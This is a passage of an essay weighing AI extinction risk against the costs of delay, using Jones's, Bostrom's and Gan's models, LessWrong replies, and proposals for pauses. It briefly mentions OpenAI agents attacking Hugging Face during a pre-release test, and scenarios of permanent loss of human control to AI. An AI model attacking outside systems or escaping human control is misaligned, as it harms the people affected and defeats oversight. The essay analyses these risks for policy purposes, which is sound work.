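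But Jones assumes that without AI the death rate would stay at 1 percent forever. Ordinary medicine would surely reduce it eventually. The acceptable risk would fall from 29 percent to about 20 percent if medicine halved the death rate in 50 years, and to about 12 percent if it did so in 20 years. Jones also compares using AI immediately with never using it, and acknowledges that waiting may be better while researchers can still lower the risk. Deciding whether to wait requires a model of timing, such as the one Bostrom published in 2026.

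### How much to spend on safety

Jones's next paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), assumes that companies will develop AI and estimates how much it is worth spending to make it safer. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 to each American, more than the country's yearly output per person of about $85,000. Spread over 10 to 20 years, that would be 5 to 10 percent of income a year. Jones compares this with the COVID-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP to limit a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent.

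The right amount to spend also depends on how much the spending reduces the risk. In his main example, there is a 1 percent risk of extinction within ten years. Spending can remove at most half of this risk, and an amount equal to one year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. The best policy is then to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year. Over the decade this adds up to 1.58 years of GDP, which removes 1 − 0.5¹·⁵⁸, or two-thirds, of the removable risk and lowers the total risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent.

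This is compatible with his other paper, in which society accepts much larger risks, just as a patient who would agree to a dangerous operation can still be willing to pay a great deal for a better surgeon.

Because the inputs are uncertain, Jones repeated the calculation 10 million times with random values, including risks between 0 and 2 percent. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1 percent of GDP a year. It was at least 1 percent in about two-thirds of the runs and zero in the rest. Spending is wasteful if the risk is tiny or if money does little to reduce it. In the main example, if the risk were 0.1 percent instead of 1 percent, the best amount would be zero.

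Jones chose his range for the effect of spending by judgement because, as Gan points out, nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the danger. The average of 8.1 percent is therefore an unreliable guide to how much to spend. There may also be too few people who can do the research, and an industry that suddenly received trillions of dollars would waste much of it. The calculation better supports the claim that the right amount could be far above current spending. It also gives regulators a useful rule. At $14.2 million per life, a measure that lowers the risk of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point is worth about $14,200 to each American, whether they pay in taxes or through slower growth.

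### Small separate risks and the death of everyone

Both of Jones's papers use a value of life estimated from small risks. Applying that value to large risks can understate how much money people would need to accept them. A worker who accepts a 1-in-100,000 risk of death for $61 has not agreed to a 1-in-100 risk for $61,000, and most people would not accept certain death for any sum. It can also overstate how much people would pay for safety, since nobody can spend more than they have.

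Jones can answer part of this objection. His growth model uses the figure of $10 million per life only to set how good life is today compared with extra consumption, not as a price for lives. The curvature of the utility function determines the rest of the trade-off. His spending model accounts for each further sacrifice hurting more than the last. Without that and one other correction, the best spending in his main example would be 40 percent of GDP instead of 15.8 percent. But he still has to assume that people's choices about tiny risks show how they would judge a risk a thousand times larger.

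The other difficulty is that extinction would kill everyone at once. Jones treats a 10 percent chance of extinction as equivalent to the certain death of 10 percent of the population, because either way each person has a 10 percent chance of dying. He acknowledges that many people feel extinction is worse, and that their view would justify taking less risk.

Safety analysts have tried to express this feeling in a formula that counts an accident with N deaths as Nᵃ, with a greater than 1. Even if a is only 1.2, the death of 8 billion people at once counts for about 96 times as much as 8 billion separate deaths. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, in *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception*, doubt that any formula based only on the number of deaths can work. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant killed nobody immediately but had enormous consequences for the industry,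 partly because people took it as a sign of worse to come. Slovic and his colleagues also point out that giving extra weight to large accidents draws safety money away from preventing small ones, which may then kill more people.

Dying alongside others does not seem worse for the person who dies than dying alone. The extra badness of extinction must therefore come from something besides the deaths of the 8 billion people now alive, such as the end of everything people have built or the absence of future generations.

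### People who do not exist yet

Extinction would also prevent the lives of everyone who might have been born later. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom argued that if these lives count, safety is far more important than speed. He imagined a civilisation that spreads through many galaxies and lasts for billions of years. Each year of delay in reaching that future would prevent a vast number of lives, but extinction would prevent all of them. If the future lasts a billion years, a delay of 10 million years would lose 1 percent of it, so the delay would be worthwhile if it reduced the risk of extinction by more than one percentage point.

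The person-affecting view, which Bostrom adopts in his 2026 paper, changes the calculation because it holds that someone who will never exist cannot miss anything. On this view, extinction is bad because it kills 8 billion people, and delay is bad because some of them die before AI's benefits arrive. This keeps trillions of possible future people from outweighing everyone alive. It also fits how most people think about having children, since few couples feel they wrong a child by not conceiving it.

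However, if held strictly, the view gives no reason to object to a policy that would make life miserable in 2200, because the people living then would not have existed without it. Almost any large policy changes who meets whom and when they have children, so within a few generations it leads to a different set of people. Most people would still object to such a policy, and most would also think something was lost if everyone now alive died peacefully at 90 and left no descendants.

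One can also give future people some weight without letting them determine the result. When Jones adds one future generation, equal in size to the present population, the best spending on safety in his main example rises from 15.8 to 29.5 percent of GDP. His argument for heavy spending doesn't depend on counting people billions of years into the future.

Caring more about the future can either lower or raise the acceptable risk. In Jones's growth model with infinite consumption, a much lower discount rate cuts the acceptable risk from 7.1 to 3.1 percent if AI does nothing for health, but raises it from 30 to 91 percent if AI also halves the death rate. Longer lives mean that more people are alive at any time, and a planner who hardly discounts the future gives that larger population almost full weight far into the future. The increase again depends on assuming that death rates would never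 fall without AI, which is much harder to believe over thousands of years than over 20.

Matthew Barnett, who favours faster AI development, rejects Bostrom's 2003 argument for a different reason. An asteroid that destroyed all complex life might leave the Earth empty, whereas an AI that killed humanity would presumably survive and could build its own civilisation, which might spread through the galaxies in our place. Barnett agrees that this would be a disaster for the 8 billion people it killed. But he argues that if intelligent life would continue either way, we cannot add Bostrom's astronomical number of lost lives to the harm, and must weigh those 8 billion deaths against the billions of lives that AI could save or improve.

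The argument works only if the AI's civilisation would be worth having. Bostrom has warned of a world full of technological marvels with nobody to experience them, like "a Disneyland without children". Barnett replies that people who expect this assume, without justification, that only biological brains can have morally valuable experiences. But even if machines could be conscious, the particular machines that killed humanity might not be, or their lives might not be good. Many people also care about the survival of humanity itself, including its languages and families, and would not accept a happy AI civilisation as a substitute.

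Barnett also objects that economists struggle to forecast the effects of a housing law over 20 years, so nobody should sacrifice people alive today for consequences over billions of years. Extinction is an exception, because we can confidently predict that it would leave no humans in any later century. It is harder to predict whether slowing AI would make extinction permanently less likely or only postpone the danger. Bostrom's arithmetic depends on a lasting reduction in risk, and Barnett is right that supporters of delay have to argue for one. He would still accept a one-year delay that cut the risk by ten percentage points, but not a ten-year delay that cut it by one.

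### Who gains and who bears the risk

A total can also hide how unevenly the gains and risks are distributed. In Jones's first model, everyone has the same income and receives the same proportional gain, so population size drops out of the equation.

Suppose instead that nine people consume 1 unit each and a tenth person consumes 3, and that their well-being follows Jones's curve with a curvature of 2. AI then doubles their total consumption from 12 units to 24. If everyone's consumption doubles, the group should accept a risk of death of up to 7.1 percent. If the richest person gets all 12 extra units, that limit falls to 0.4 percent. The other nine gain nothing, so they should accept no risk, although economic statistics would show the same doubling in total consumption.

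Jones notes that poor people have more reason to gamble on growth than rich people. With a curvature of 2, someone who consumes half the American average values a year of life at 2.5 years of consumption and should go ahead even at a 2 percent yearly risk. Someone who consumes twice the average values it at 13 years and should refuse even at 1 percent. These figures assume that AI would make the poor person 10 percent richer every year. The people who decide how fast to build AI are mostly rich and expect to own a large share of what it earns.

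The formula also fails for the very poor. It sets well-being at 7 − 1/c, which falls to zero when consumption is a seventh of the American average, or about $5,700 a year. Taken literally, it implies that the billions of people who consume less than that would be better off dead, which is plainly false. Jones fitted his curve to the average American, so it is unsuitable for deciding what risks a farmer in Malawi ought to accept.

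### Risks that people choose and risks they cannot refuse

The workers whose wages determine the value of a statistical life chose their jobs, at least in principle. In 1969 the engineer Chauncey Starr tried to measure how much difference choice makes to the risks people accept. In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk*, he assumed that society finds an acceptable balance between benefits and deaths by trial and error, so past accident records should reveal how much danger people accept for a given benefit. He concluded that people accept risks about 1,000 times greater from voluntary activities, such as skiing, than from things imposed on them, such as food preservatives. He also found that acceptable risk rises roughly with the cube of the benefit, so an activity twice as beneficial could be eight times as dangerous and still be acceptable.

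Later researchers disputed both numbers. Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, reanalysed Starr's data and found that risk rose with the 1.8th power of the benefit for voluntary activities and the sixth power for involuntary ones, though the involuntary line was based on only three points: cars, airlines and electricity. The two lines crossed, so there was no constant ratio between them, and Otway and Cohen called any such figure speculative. The inputs were also uncertain. Starr valued electricity at about $1,000 per American a year, but another reasonable method gave $100.

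Starr's assumption that trial and error had produced a balance people accepted also looks doubtful, because when psychologists asked people, most said that the current risks of most activities were too high. Slovic and colleagues report that people do tolerate more risk from activities they find beneficial, as Starr thought. But besides whether a risk is chosen, people also care whether it is familiar, whether they can control it, whether it is shared fairly and whether it could kill very many at once. When laypeople rate a technology as riskier than experts do, they often know roughly how many people it kills and are giving weight to these other features.

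Extinction through AI rates badly on all of these factors. It is unfamiliar, potentially uncontrollable and as catastrophic as a danger can be, and people can't avoid it by not using AI. A value of life estimated from workers' wages therefore probably understates how much people object to the risk. No one knows the right correction, but even a modest one would matter. If an imposed risk had to be ten times smaller than a chosen one to be acceptable, Jones's limit of 29 percent would fall to 2.9 percent. With Starr's factor of 1,000, it would fall to about 0.03 percent.

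Supporters of speed can reply that a pause is also imposed on people. A woman dying of cancer did not choose her disease, and she might gladly accept a large risk for the chance of a cure. But she cannot take the risk of AI for herself alone, and a government that stops AI refuses it on her behalf. Whether imposing a pause is as bad as imposing the risk depends on a long-standing moral dispute. Many people, and most legal systems, treat creating a new danger as worse than failing to remove an old one, so a company may not risk killing a stranger to save two others. People who judge only by outcomes see no difference between a death from a new danger and a death from an old one.

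Surveys of what risks people tolerate cannot settle that dispute, but they suggest that it matters who decides. Since individuals cannot accept or refuse this risk separately, the nearest thing to consent is a decision by institutions that answer to the people at risk. National governments can provide only part of that consent. Americans make up about 4 percent of the world's population, so even a unanimous vote in the United States would leave out the other 96 percent.

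## Calculating whether delay is worth its cost

The people at risk, or institutions acting for them, could also accept the gamble later. Jones compared using advanced AI immediately with never using it, but many people who want a pause hope to build it once it is safer. Waiting is worthwhile if the danger falls enough to make up for the deaths during the delay.

### Bostrom's model of when to launch

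The heart patient in Bostrom's surgery analogy can delay the operation in the hope of getting a more skilful surgeon, but may die of the disease first. Bostrom's 2026 paper analyses this dilemma with a series of increasingly complicated models.

He begins with a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. Without it, he assumes, people have 40 years left on average. If it succeeds, it brings treatments that restore youth, and from then on everyone dies at the rate of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 percent a year. That corresponds to a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it fails, everyone dies at once. With a chance of failure x, launching raises life expectancy when

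(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below 97 percent. The general condition is

x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁)/(q₁ × m₀),

where m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, and q₀ and q₁ are the quality of life before and after. If superintelligence gave people 60 years instead of 40, the limit would be 33 percent, or 67 percent if life also became twice as good.

The 97 percent limit therefore depends almost entirely on rejuvenation, which no treatment has yet achieved in people. If AI only cured cancer and this added three years to the average life, the limit would be 7 percent. Bostrom told critics of the 97 percent figure that it would be misleading to call such a risk acceptable. The calculation shows only that, under his assumptions, AI would raise life expectancy if the risk were below that limit.

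In the next model, people can wait while researchers make the system safer, and the risk falls by a fixed percentage each year. If the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by a tenth each year (to 45 percent, then 40.5), the best wait is 9.4 years. If it starts at 5 percent, launching at once is best. The best wait is shorter when progress is either very fast or very slow. If a 50 percent risk halves every year, the best wait is about four years. If it falls by only 1 percent a year, waiting reduces the risk too little to justify the deaths that occur in the meantime.

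Bostrom then adds assumptions about how people value their future. The waits in this table come from his results for a risk that falls by a tenth each year. The limits follow from his formulas.

| Assumption, added to those above it | Highest risk worth taking if the choice is now or never | Best wait from a 20% risk | Best wait from a 50% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every year of life counts equally | 97% | 8 months | 9.4 years |
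| Each year counts 3% less than the one before | 44% | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
| Life after success is twice as good | 72% | None | 6.7 years |
| Extra years matter less to people who already have many | 61% | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |

Discounting later years by 3 percent more than halves the limit, because most of the 1,400 years are so far away that they hardly count. The full 1,400 years are then worth as much as 33 undiscounted years, and the ordinary 40 are worth 18, so success makes life less than twice as valuable instead of 35 times as valuable. The last assumption reflects ordinary caution, since few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or killed them. With all these assumptions combined, people who start with a 50 percent risk launch when the risk has fallen to about 21 percent.

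### Developing quickly and pausing late

Bostrom's practical advice comes from a more detailed model, in which the speed of safety research changes over time. Before AGI exists, researchers can study only its weaker predecessors. Once they have AGI, they can test it under controlled conditions and use it in their research, so he expects progress to be rapid at first and then slow down. In one scenario the risk falls at a yearly rate of 70 percent for the first three to four months, 25 percent for the next year, 5 percent for five more years and 2 percent after that.

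A risk of 50 percent would then fall to about 35 percent after the first stage and 26 percent after the second. Another five years would lower it only to 20 percent, so the best pause lasts 1.3 years. Bostrom summarises his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning developers should reach AGI quickly and then be ready to pause before releasing it widely.

Launching AGI sooner can mean accepting more risk. Suppose AGI would normally arrive in five years, and safety research would reduce the risk by 5 percent in each of those years. If developers then paused for 1.3 years, they would launch at a risk of about 20 percent. If they could reach AGI today, the best choice in Bostrom's model would be to do so, pause for the same 1.3 years and launch at a risk of 26 percent, which is five years earlier and about six percentage points riskier.

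The advice to pause late depends on the burst of progress, and Bostrom assumed its size. It is sensible to expect a burst, since engineers usually learn more from a working machine than from a sketch. But a system that can plan and deceive may be dangerous while researchers are still studying it. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, before their release. A late pause also requires a developer with time to spare, and Bostrom notes that any lead among the top companies is a few months.

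He also models the case where nobody knows how dangerous the finished system is but researchers can test it. A system fails each test with a probability equal to its actual risk, so one with a 20 percent chance of killing everyone passes four times out of five. Even these crude tests help. If AGI arrives in five years and the risk falls by 5 percent a year until then, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 20.2 to 17.3 percent. In other scenarios, testing shortens the pause because good results let people launch sooner. A government that fixed the length of a pause in advance would lose the ability to adjust it to test results.

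Bostrom acknowledges that he counts only people alive today and sets aside what he calls "arcane" matters, such as the moral status of digital minds. Nobody can simply choose the date of superintelligence, and people's interests differ, since the old, the sick and the poor have more reason to hurry. He asks readers not to fixate on the exact numbers and says that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

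### A simple rule for waiting

A simpler version of Bostrom's formula, which does not appear in his paper, makes it easier to see what drives the result. Call the present risk p, the risk a year from now p′ and the yearly death rate m. If superintelligence launches now, each person has a chance of 1 − p of living to enjoy it. If it launches in a year, the person must first survive the year, so the chance is (1 − m)(1 − p′). The second is larger when

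p − p′ > m(1 − p′).

Waiting another year is worthwhile if the risk falls by more than the yearly death rate multiplied by the chance of success.

The table applies the rule to a risk that starts at 50 percent and falls by a tenth each year. It uses Bostrom's death rate of 2.5 percent (one in 40) and the current world rate of about 0.76 percent (62 million deaths among about 8.2 billion people). The last three columns are in percentage points.

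| Years already waited | Risk of launching now | Fall in risk over the next year | Loss from deaths at 2.5% | Loss from deaths at 0.76% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 5.00 | 1.38 | 0.42 |
| 5 | 29.5% | 2.95 | 1.84 | 0.56 |
| 8 | 21.5% | 2.15 | 2.02 | 0.61 |
| 9 | 19.4% | 1.94 | 2.06 | 0.63 |
| 18 | 7.5% | 0.75 | 2.33 | 0.71 |
| 19 | 6.8% | 0.68 | 2.35 | 0.71 |

People should stop waiting after 9 years with Bostrom's rate and after 19 with the world rate. His full formula gives slightly longer waits, 9.4 and 20.0 years, because it uses continuous time and also counts the ordinary years people live while they wait.

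Bostrom uses a constant annual death rate of 2.5 percent because it gives people an average of 40 more years. But it implies that about 200 million people will die next year, more than three times the real number, because most people with 40 years left will die late in that period rather than at a steady rate. The world's current death rate is too low over long periods, since the people alive today will die faster as they age and the calculation excludes the babies who keep the average low. A constant rate of 1 percent would give a wait of about 17 years.

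The choice of death rate changes several of Bostrom's results.

| Starting risk | Yearly fall in risk | Best wait at 2.5% | Best wait at 0.76% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | A tenth | None | None |
| 5% | Half | 7 months | 2.4 years |
| 20% | A tenth | 8 months | 11 years |
| 20% | Half | 2.6 years | 4.3 years |
| 50% | A hundredth | None | 25 years |
| 50% | A tenth | 9.4 years | 20 years |

The third column matches the paper. (One entry elsewhere in the paper's table is a misprint. It gives a wait of 14.3 years for a 95 percent risk that falls by 1 percent a year, but the formula gives 31.4, as a reader pointed out on the forum LessWrong.) Bostrom concludes that waits are usually short unless the risk is very high. But with a realistic death rate, a 20 percent risk can justify waiting more than a decade. His conclusion still holds for low risks and for very fast safety progress.

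People who also care about future generations can use the same rule with a different death rate. Binder's *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (2021) weighs the risk of launching AGI against the risk that something else, such as a war or a pandemic, destroys humanity first. Binder was surprised how easily it could be rational to accept a risk of a few percent, even when future generations count. Suppose the yearly chance of extinction from other causes is 0.1 percent, and the risk from launching starts at 50 percent and falls by a tenth each year. The rule would then justify waiting almost 38 years, until the risk from launching was below 1 percent.

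### How much safer a year must make us

The waiting rule assumes that superintelligence would end nearly all deaths. Anyone who expects less from it can calculate how much a year's delay must lower the risk of extinction to save as many lives as it loses. This break-even reduction is the number of deaths the delay would cause, divided by the world's population.

| What AI would achieve | Deaths from a year's delay | Break-even fall in the risk of extinction |
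|---|---|---|
| Prevents every death | 62 million | 0.76 points (1 in 130) |
| Almost ends cancer deaths, as Amodei expects | 8.4 million | 0.10 points (1 in 980) |
| Helps some cancer patients, with the invented inputs used earlier | 370,000 | 0.0045 points (1 in 22,000) |
| Helps very few, as a sceptic might assume | 4,000 | 0.00005 points (1 in 2 million) |

These thresholds are upper limits because a delay does patients no harm if the launch would have killed them anyway. With a 50 percent chance of failure, each threshold falls by about half. Counting years of life instead of deaths would lower the three smaller figures further, since most people who die of cancer are old. But the table leaves out illness and lost income, which make delay more harmful.

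Suppose a year of safety research removes a tenth of the risk. If we accept the AI researchers' median estimate of 5 percent, and treat all of it as a risk of extinction, the research removes half a percentage point, which is enough to justify the delay in every row but the first. If we accept the superforecasters' 0.38 percent, it removes 0.038 percentage points, which is enough only in the last two rows. A year's pause is therefore justified on both estimates if AI would help only some cancer patients, but only on the researchers' estimate if AI would almost end deaths from cancer.

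People can easily confuse cutting a risk by a tenth with cutting it by ten percentage points. Cutting it by a tenth removes 5 percentage points from a 50 percent risk but only 0.1 from a 1 percent risk. A delay also cannot remove more risk than exists. If AI would prevent every death, a 5 percent risk could not justify a pause much longer than six and a half years, even if the pause made AI perfectly safe.

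The charity evaluator GiveWell worked out an early test of a similar kind for people who count future generations. The test compares the added danger from AI arriving sooner with the benefit of fewer years exposed to other causes of extinction. GiveWell used forecasts from a Future of Humanity Institute conference, where the median participant put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 19 percent, including 5 points from AI. The other 14 points, spread evenly over the 85 years from 2015, come to about 0.16 points a year. To offset that, a year's delay would have to remove about a thirtieth of the danger from AI. This again assumes that safe AI would make the other dangers negligible.

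### The replies to Bostrom

Bostrom also posted his paper on LessWrong, a forum with a long history of debate about the dangers of AI, and answered many of the objections there. The AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit pointed out that ordinary people want things that a count of healthy years leaves out. They want their children to have happy lives and the world not to end, and they may want to live in a world they understand. Bostrom agreed that people have such wishes, but replied that while concern for children is a reason to wait, concern for parents is a reason to hurry. He added that the wish for the world not to end belongs in a separate analysis, which he has left for possible future work.

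The reply about parents is fair, but the other reply doesn't account for the many people alive today who want humanity to outlive them. Even a view that counts only existing people can count what those people want.

Another commenter reran Bostrom's model for people who would give up 10 percent of their life expectancy for future generations. If the risk starts at 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year, selfish people would wait 8 months and could expect 1,120 more years of life. The less selfish would wait 11 years and could still expect 1,008. The longer wait would cut the risk at launch from about 19 percent to 6 percent. People willing to give up half of their life expectancy would wait at least 28 years in every case the commenter examined. Using the world's actual death rate, with no sacrifice, also gives a wait of 11 years, so there are two separate reasons to think that Bostrom's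 8 months is too short.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, objected to the moral view itself. He argued that earlier generations who followed it would have gambled everything on tiny chances of immortality, and that humanity would probably have died out long ago. He also argued that almost any politician would call it a catastrophe if everyone became infertile but lived happily until death, although nobody now alive would die sooner. Bostrom answered that governments come closer to serving their present citizens than to serving all possible future people, since they spend far more on present comforts than on storing nuclear waste safely. He said the view might be one part of a more plausible one, but did not claim that it was correct.

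Both have a point about politics. Governments give the distant future little weight, but they do give it some, and the commenter's calculation shows that even a small weight can change the answer by a decade.

Another objection starts from a footnote in which Bostrom writes that the risk of doom can also mean the expected share of people who die. In his simplest model, a 97 percent chance that everyone dies is therefore no worse than the certain death of 97 percent of people so that the rest can live for 1,400 years. Most people would find the second deal monstrous, though it is better in one way, because the survivors could have children and humanity would continue. Bostrom replied that killing a randomly chosen part of the population may differ morally from letting technology advance, and that many people also care whether the outcome is equal. These are good reasons not to equate the two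 deals, but his calculation leaves them out, so they are also reasons not to rely on it alone.

Several commenters complained that he treats superintelligence as almost the only way to a much longer life. He does write that it might make sense to wait 50 years for superintelligence if doctors became confident that ageing would slow by 90 percent within five years, but he doesn't estimate how likely such a breakthrough is. In the discussion he agreed that better longevity medicine would justify a longer wait, though progress so far has been slow. Most of that research could continue during a pause limited to frontier models.

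In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström says the paper shocked him because Bostrom had done so much to make people take extinction seriously. He suspects that policymakers will quote its conclusions, while Bostrom can always say he was only exploring one moral view. Häggström thinks scholars are responsible for what they choose to publish first. He also doubts that the calculation reflects what people want. He expects that most people, if asked what risk of an AI apocalypse in 2030 they would accept for the chance to live to 1,000, would call the question crazy rather than answer 95 percent, 20 percent or even 1 percent.

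Häggström notes that Bostrom sometimes favours immediate launch even at a risk of 95 percent. In the simplest timing model, that happens only if waiting brings no safety progress. If the risk falls by even 0.1 percent a year, the best choice is to wait almost 17 years. Häggström's better objection concerns consent, which Bostrom's paper never mentions. He accepts that requiring everyone on Earth to consent would amount to a ban, but wants a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone builds superintelligence.

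Bostrom told Kulveit that the patient in his analogy presumably makes the final decision about the operation, and that anyone can analyse the consequences of a choice without settling who should make it. This is true, but a surgeon who has shown that an operation would raise life expectancy still may not perform it on a patient who refuses. Likewise, the world can use the calculation to help decide whether to delay AI, but it still has to make that decision itself.

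### What researchers could do with the time

All these calculations depend on how quickly safety research reduces the risk, which nobody has measured. Experts disagree even about whether that research will take years or decades.

According to Gan's summary, Amodei argued in September 2026 that slower progress in capabilities could give researchers an extra year or two to work on alignment, interpretability (understanding what happens inside a model) and testing. He believes this could greatly reduce the risk, partly because he thinks current models allow safety research to achieve much more. Häggström reports that Amodei had taken a different position in an essay earlier that year, insisting that pushing ahead with capabilities was the only way.

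If Amodei is right about what the extra time would achieve, his proposal easily passes the break-even test. Suppose the danger from AI is 10 percent and a two-year delay halves it. Even if AI would otherwise have ended all deaths immediately, the delay would add about 1.5 percentage points to a person's risk of death and remove 5. If research during the delay lowered the danger only from 10 percent to 9, the delay would fail the test under that assumption, but it would pass if AI would otherwise have ended only most deaths from cancer.

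Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, thinks researchers will need many years. That would make a short pause less useful, though a longer one could still be a good idea. Suppose the risk stays at 50 percent for ten years, while researchers lay the groundwork, and then drops to 10 percent. At an annual death rate of 0.76 percent, a two-year pause would lead to the deaths of 1.5 percent of people without reducing the risk. A ten-year pause would lead to the deaths of about 7 percent, but raise the chance of a successful launch from 50 to 90 percent. Someone who applied the waiting rule one year at a time would give up after the first year, because the risk had not fallen. The rule works only if progress is steady or slows down. Otherwise one has to compare the whole delay with the whole reduction in risk.

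Gan models how much a limited delay can improve safety. The model covers the period from the first AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts at almost every mental task. Drawing on the AI Futures Project's judgements, Gan assumes that at full speed this period lasts 18 months and carries a 75 percent chance of permanent loss of human control, an average hazard of almost 8 percent a month.

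A government in the model promises to keep the monthly hazard below a ceiling of roughly 1 percent and to delay no stage of development by more than 12 months, because a rival would need about a year to catch up. Without new safety research, the final system's hazard would be about 57 times the ceiling, so researchers have to halve it nearly six times. Gan estimates that each halving takes just under three months if a company devotes all its computing power to safety research, or a little over 17 months in total. The company has at most 30 months, the original 18 plus the permitted 12. If safety research is less than 57 percent as productive as Gan assumes, the government cannot keep both promises under any policy.

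One policy that can do so at only slightly higher productivity is to put all computing power into safety research at first and then develop the system at the original speed. This is possible because the supply of computing power quadruples each year in the model. A company that starts a year late can therefore repeat its original research with an eighth of its computers instead of half, leaving more for safety work.

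If safety research is only just productive enough for this to work, the chance of catastrophe is the 8 percent mentioned earlier, and customers lose 13 percent of five years' services, including everything from the first two years. If it is as productive as Gan assumes, the version with the smallest loss needs only seven and a half months of safety work at the start, and customers lose 4.1 percent.

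Gan does not convert the safety gained and the services lost to one unit, but a rough conversion is enough in this scenario. A year's delay could add at most 0.76 points of risk by postponing cures, while the policy removes 67 points. On Jones's figures, removing 67 points of risk is worth about 160 years of income to someone with 40 years left to live, if loss of control is as bad as death. Such figures are unreliable for risks this large, but no plausible correction would make 13 percent of five years of AI services worth more than the reduction in risk.

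The conversion matters much more to people who think the danger is small. If the risk at full speed were 0.75 percent and the policy reduced it in the same proportion, the policy would remove 0.67 percentage points. That reduction is slightly smaller than the loss from a year's delay if AI could prevent every death, but much larger than the loss if AI mainly helped some cancer patients.

The dispute between Amodei and Lifland can also be expressed in the model as a disagreement about how productive safety research is. If it were a fifth as productive as Gan assumes, a company would need about seven years, instead of 17 months, to make the final system safe enough. The 8 percent is an illustration rather than a forecast, because Gan took the productivity figure from the AI Futures Project's judgements.

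What companies do during a pause matters as much as its length. Gan distinguishes the danger of building a stronger system from the danger of using the present one. A pause stops the first danger, but the second continues every month the pause lasts. If companies take the computers they would have used to build stronger systems and use them only to serve more customers, people give up later benefits and learn little about safety. A law that only forbids larger models might have no better result.

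A pause can also make AI more dangerous. Bostrom warns that work might move to less careful companies or countries, or into military programmes that escape the rules. If chips and algorithms keep improving during the pause, the first models after it could be far more capable than the last ones before it, with no time to adapt. A commenter on LessWrong replied that these scenarios describe a failed pause, and that a successful one would also stop research on algorithms. But a government has to choose a pause that it can enforce, so when it estimates how much a pause would reduce risk, it should allow for the chance that the pause fails.

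### Whether a pause would end

The waiting times in these models depend on the assumption that somebody eventually launches the system. Bostrom fears that a pause meant to be brief could become a "permaban" and people would never get the benefits.

He describes two ways in which this could happen. A swimmer at the edge of cold water may decide every minute to jump in the next one, and a government may treat the launch date in the same way. Alternatively, most of the people in charge may always be healthy and in middle age. They would prefer to wait a few decades, and when those decades have passed, their successors would feel the same. (One commenter thought that Bostrom's own model had this flaw and would recommend the same wait every year. It does not. If the best wait is 9.4 years today, the risk will have fallen by next year and the best wait will be 8.4.)

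Katja Grace, by contrast, thinks a pause would end. This is a reasonable expectation, because companies and countries could gain a great deal by being first to resume, and patients and their families would press for treatments. Bostrom himself thinks competition would probably prevent endless postponement if several countries or companies could build the system. He worries more about a single dominant power or an international body with wide discretion.

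Some pauses end quickly, while others last for decades. In 1974 biologists called for a halt to certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. They had agreed on a specific problem to solve and wanted to get back to work, and they resumed under safety rules within about two years. The United States banned civil supersonic flight over land in 1973, and the ban lasted more than half a century.

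The break-even test can also include the risk that a pause becomes permanent. In Bostrom's simplest model, people without superintelligence live 40 years instead of 1,400, so never building it is almost as bad for them as extinction. If a one-year pause has a 2 percent chance of becoming permanent, the break-even fall in risk rises from 0.76 to about 2.7 percentage points. For someone who expects AI to save 370,000 cancer patients a year, a permanent pause would be a much smaller loss. Forty years without those treatments would mean about 15 million more deaths, and a 2 percent chance of that raises the break-even fall from 0.0045 to about 0.008 percentage points.

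Because a later generation can repeal a ban but nobody can undo extinction, people who care about the long future have a strong reason to err on the side of delay. The possibility of repeal matters little to people who count only those now alive, because a repeal in 2100 would come too late for almost everyone alive today.

The pauses that are easiest to end also tend to be the shortest. If the leading company stops on its own, its pause lasts only until a competitor catches up, which at present would take a few months. A national moratorium can last longer, but officials may keep it in force after the reason for it has gone. A strict worldwide ban would give researchers the most time and keep rivals from overtaking, but no country would be free to continue if the ban stayed in force after it was no longer needed. Legislators could reduce that danger by making a pause expire unless they vote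 to renew it, but it might then expire before the research has succeeded.

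## Choosing a rule when the figures cannot settle the matter

Legislators who write an expiry date into a pause must choose the date before anyone knows how quickly safety research will progress. Regulators of new technology are often in this position. While a technology is young, they can still shape it easily but cannot foresee its effects. By the time the effects are clear, companies and customers depend on it. This is known as the Collingridge dilemma, and Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) applies it to AI.

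Amodei writes that in 2023 and 2024, Anthropic could see that AI might one day help people make biological weapons, but not what form the danger would take or how to test for it. A law written then might have created pointless paperwork while missing the main dangers. Anthropic therefore supported laws that make developers disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents. In June 2026, Amodei argued that the dangers had become clear enough for binding rules. The weakness of this approach is that Congress can take several years to act, and he worries that the first measures are already at least a year behind the technology. Waiting for better figures is also a decision, because companies keep training models in the meantime.

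### Four ways to decide

Suppose a new model could speed up medicine but might also kill all 8 billion people. Holding it back for a year of tests would remove the danger but lead to 8 million deaths, close to the loss that Amodei's views on cancer imply. The regulator could instead let only supervised laboratories and hospitals use it that year, which would avoid three-quarters of those deaths but leave a tenth of the danger. The table gives the expected deaths under each policy. All the inputs are invented.

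| Chance of disaster if released | Release now | Supervised use | Hold for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.8 million | 2.1 million | 8 million |
| 0.1% | 8 million | 2.8 million | 8 million |
| 1% | 80 million | 10 million | 8 million |
| 5% | 400 million | 42 million | 8 million |

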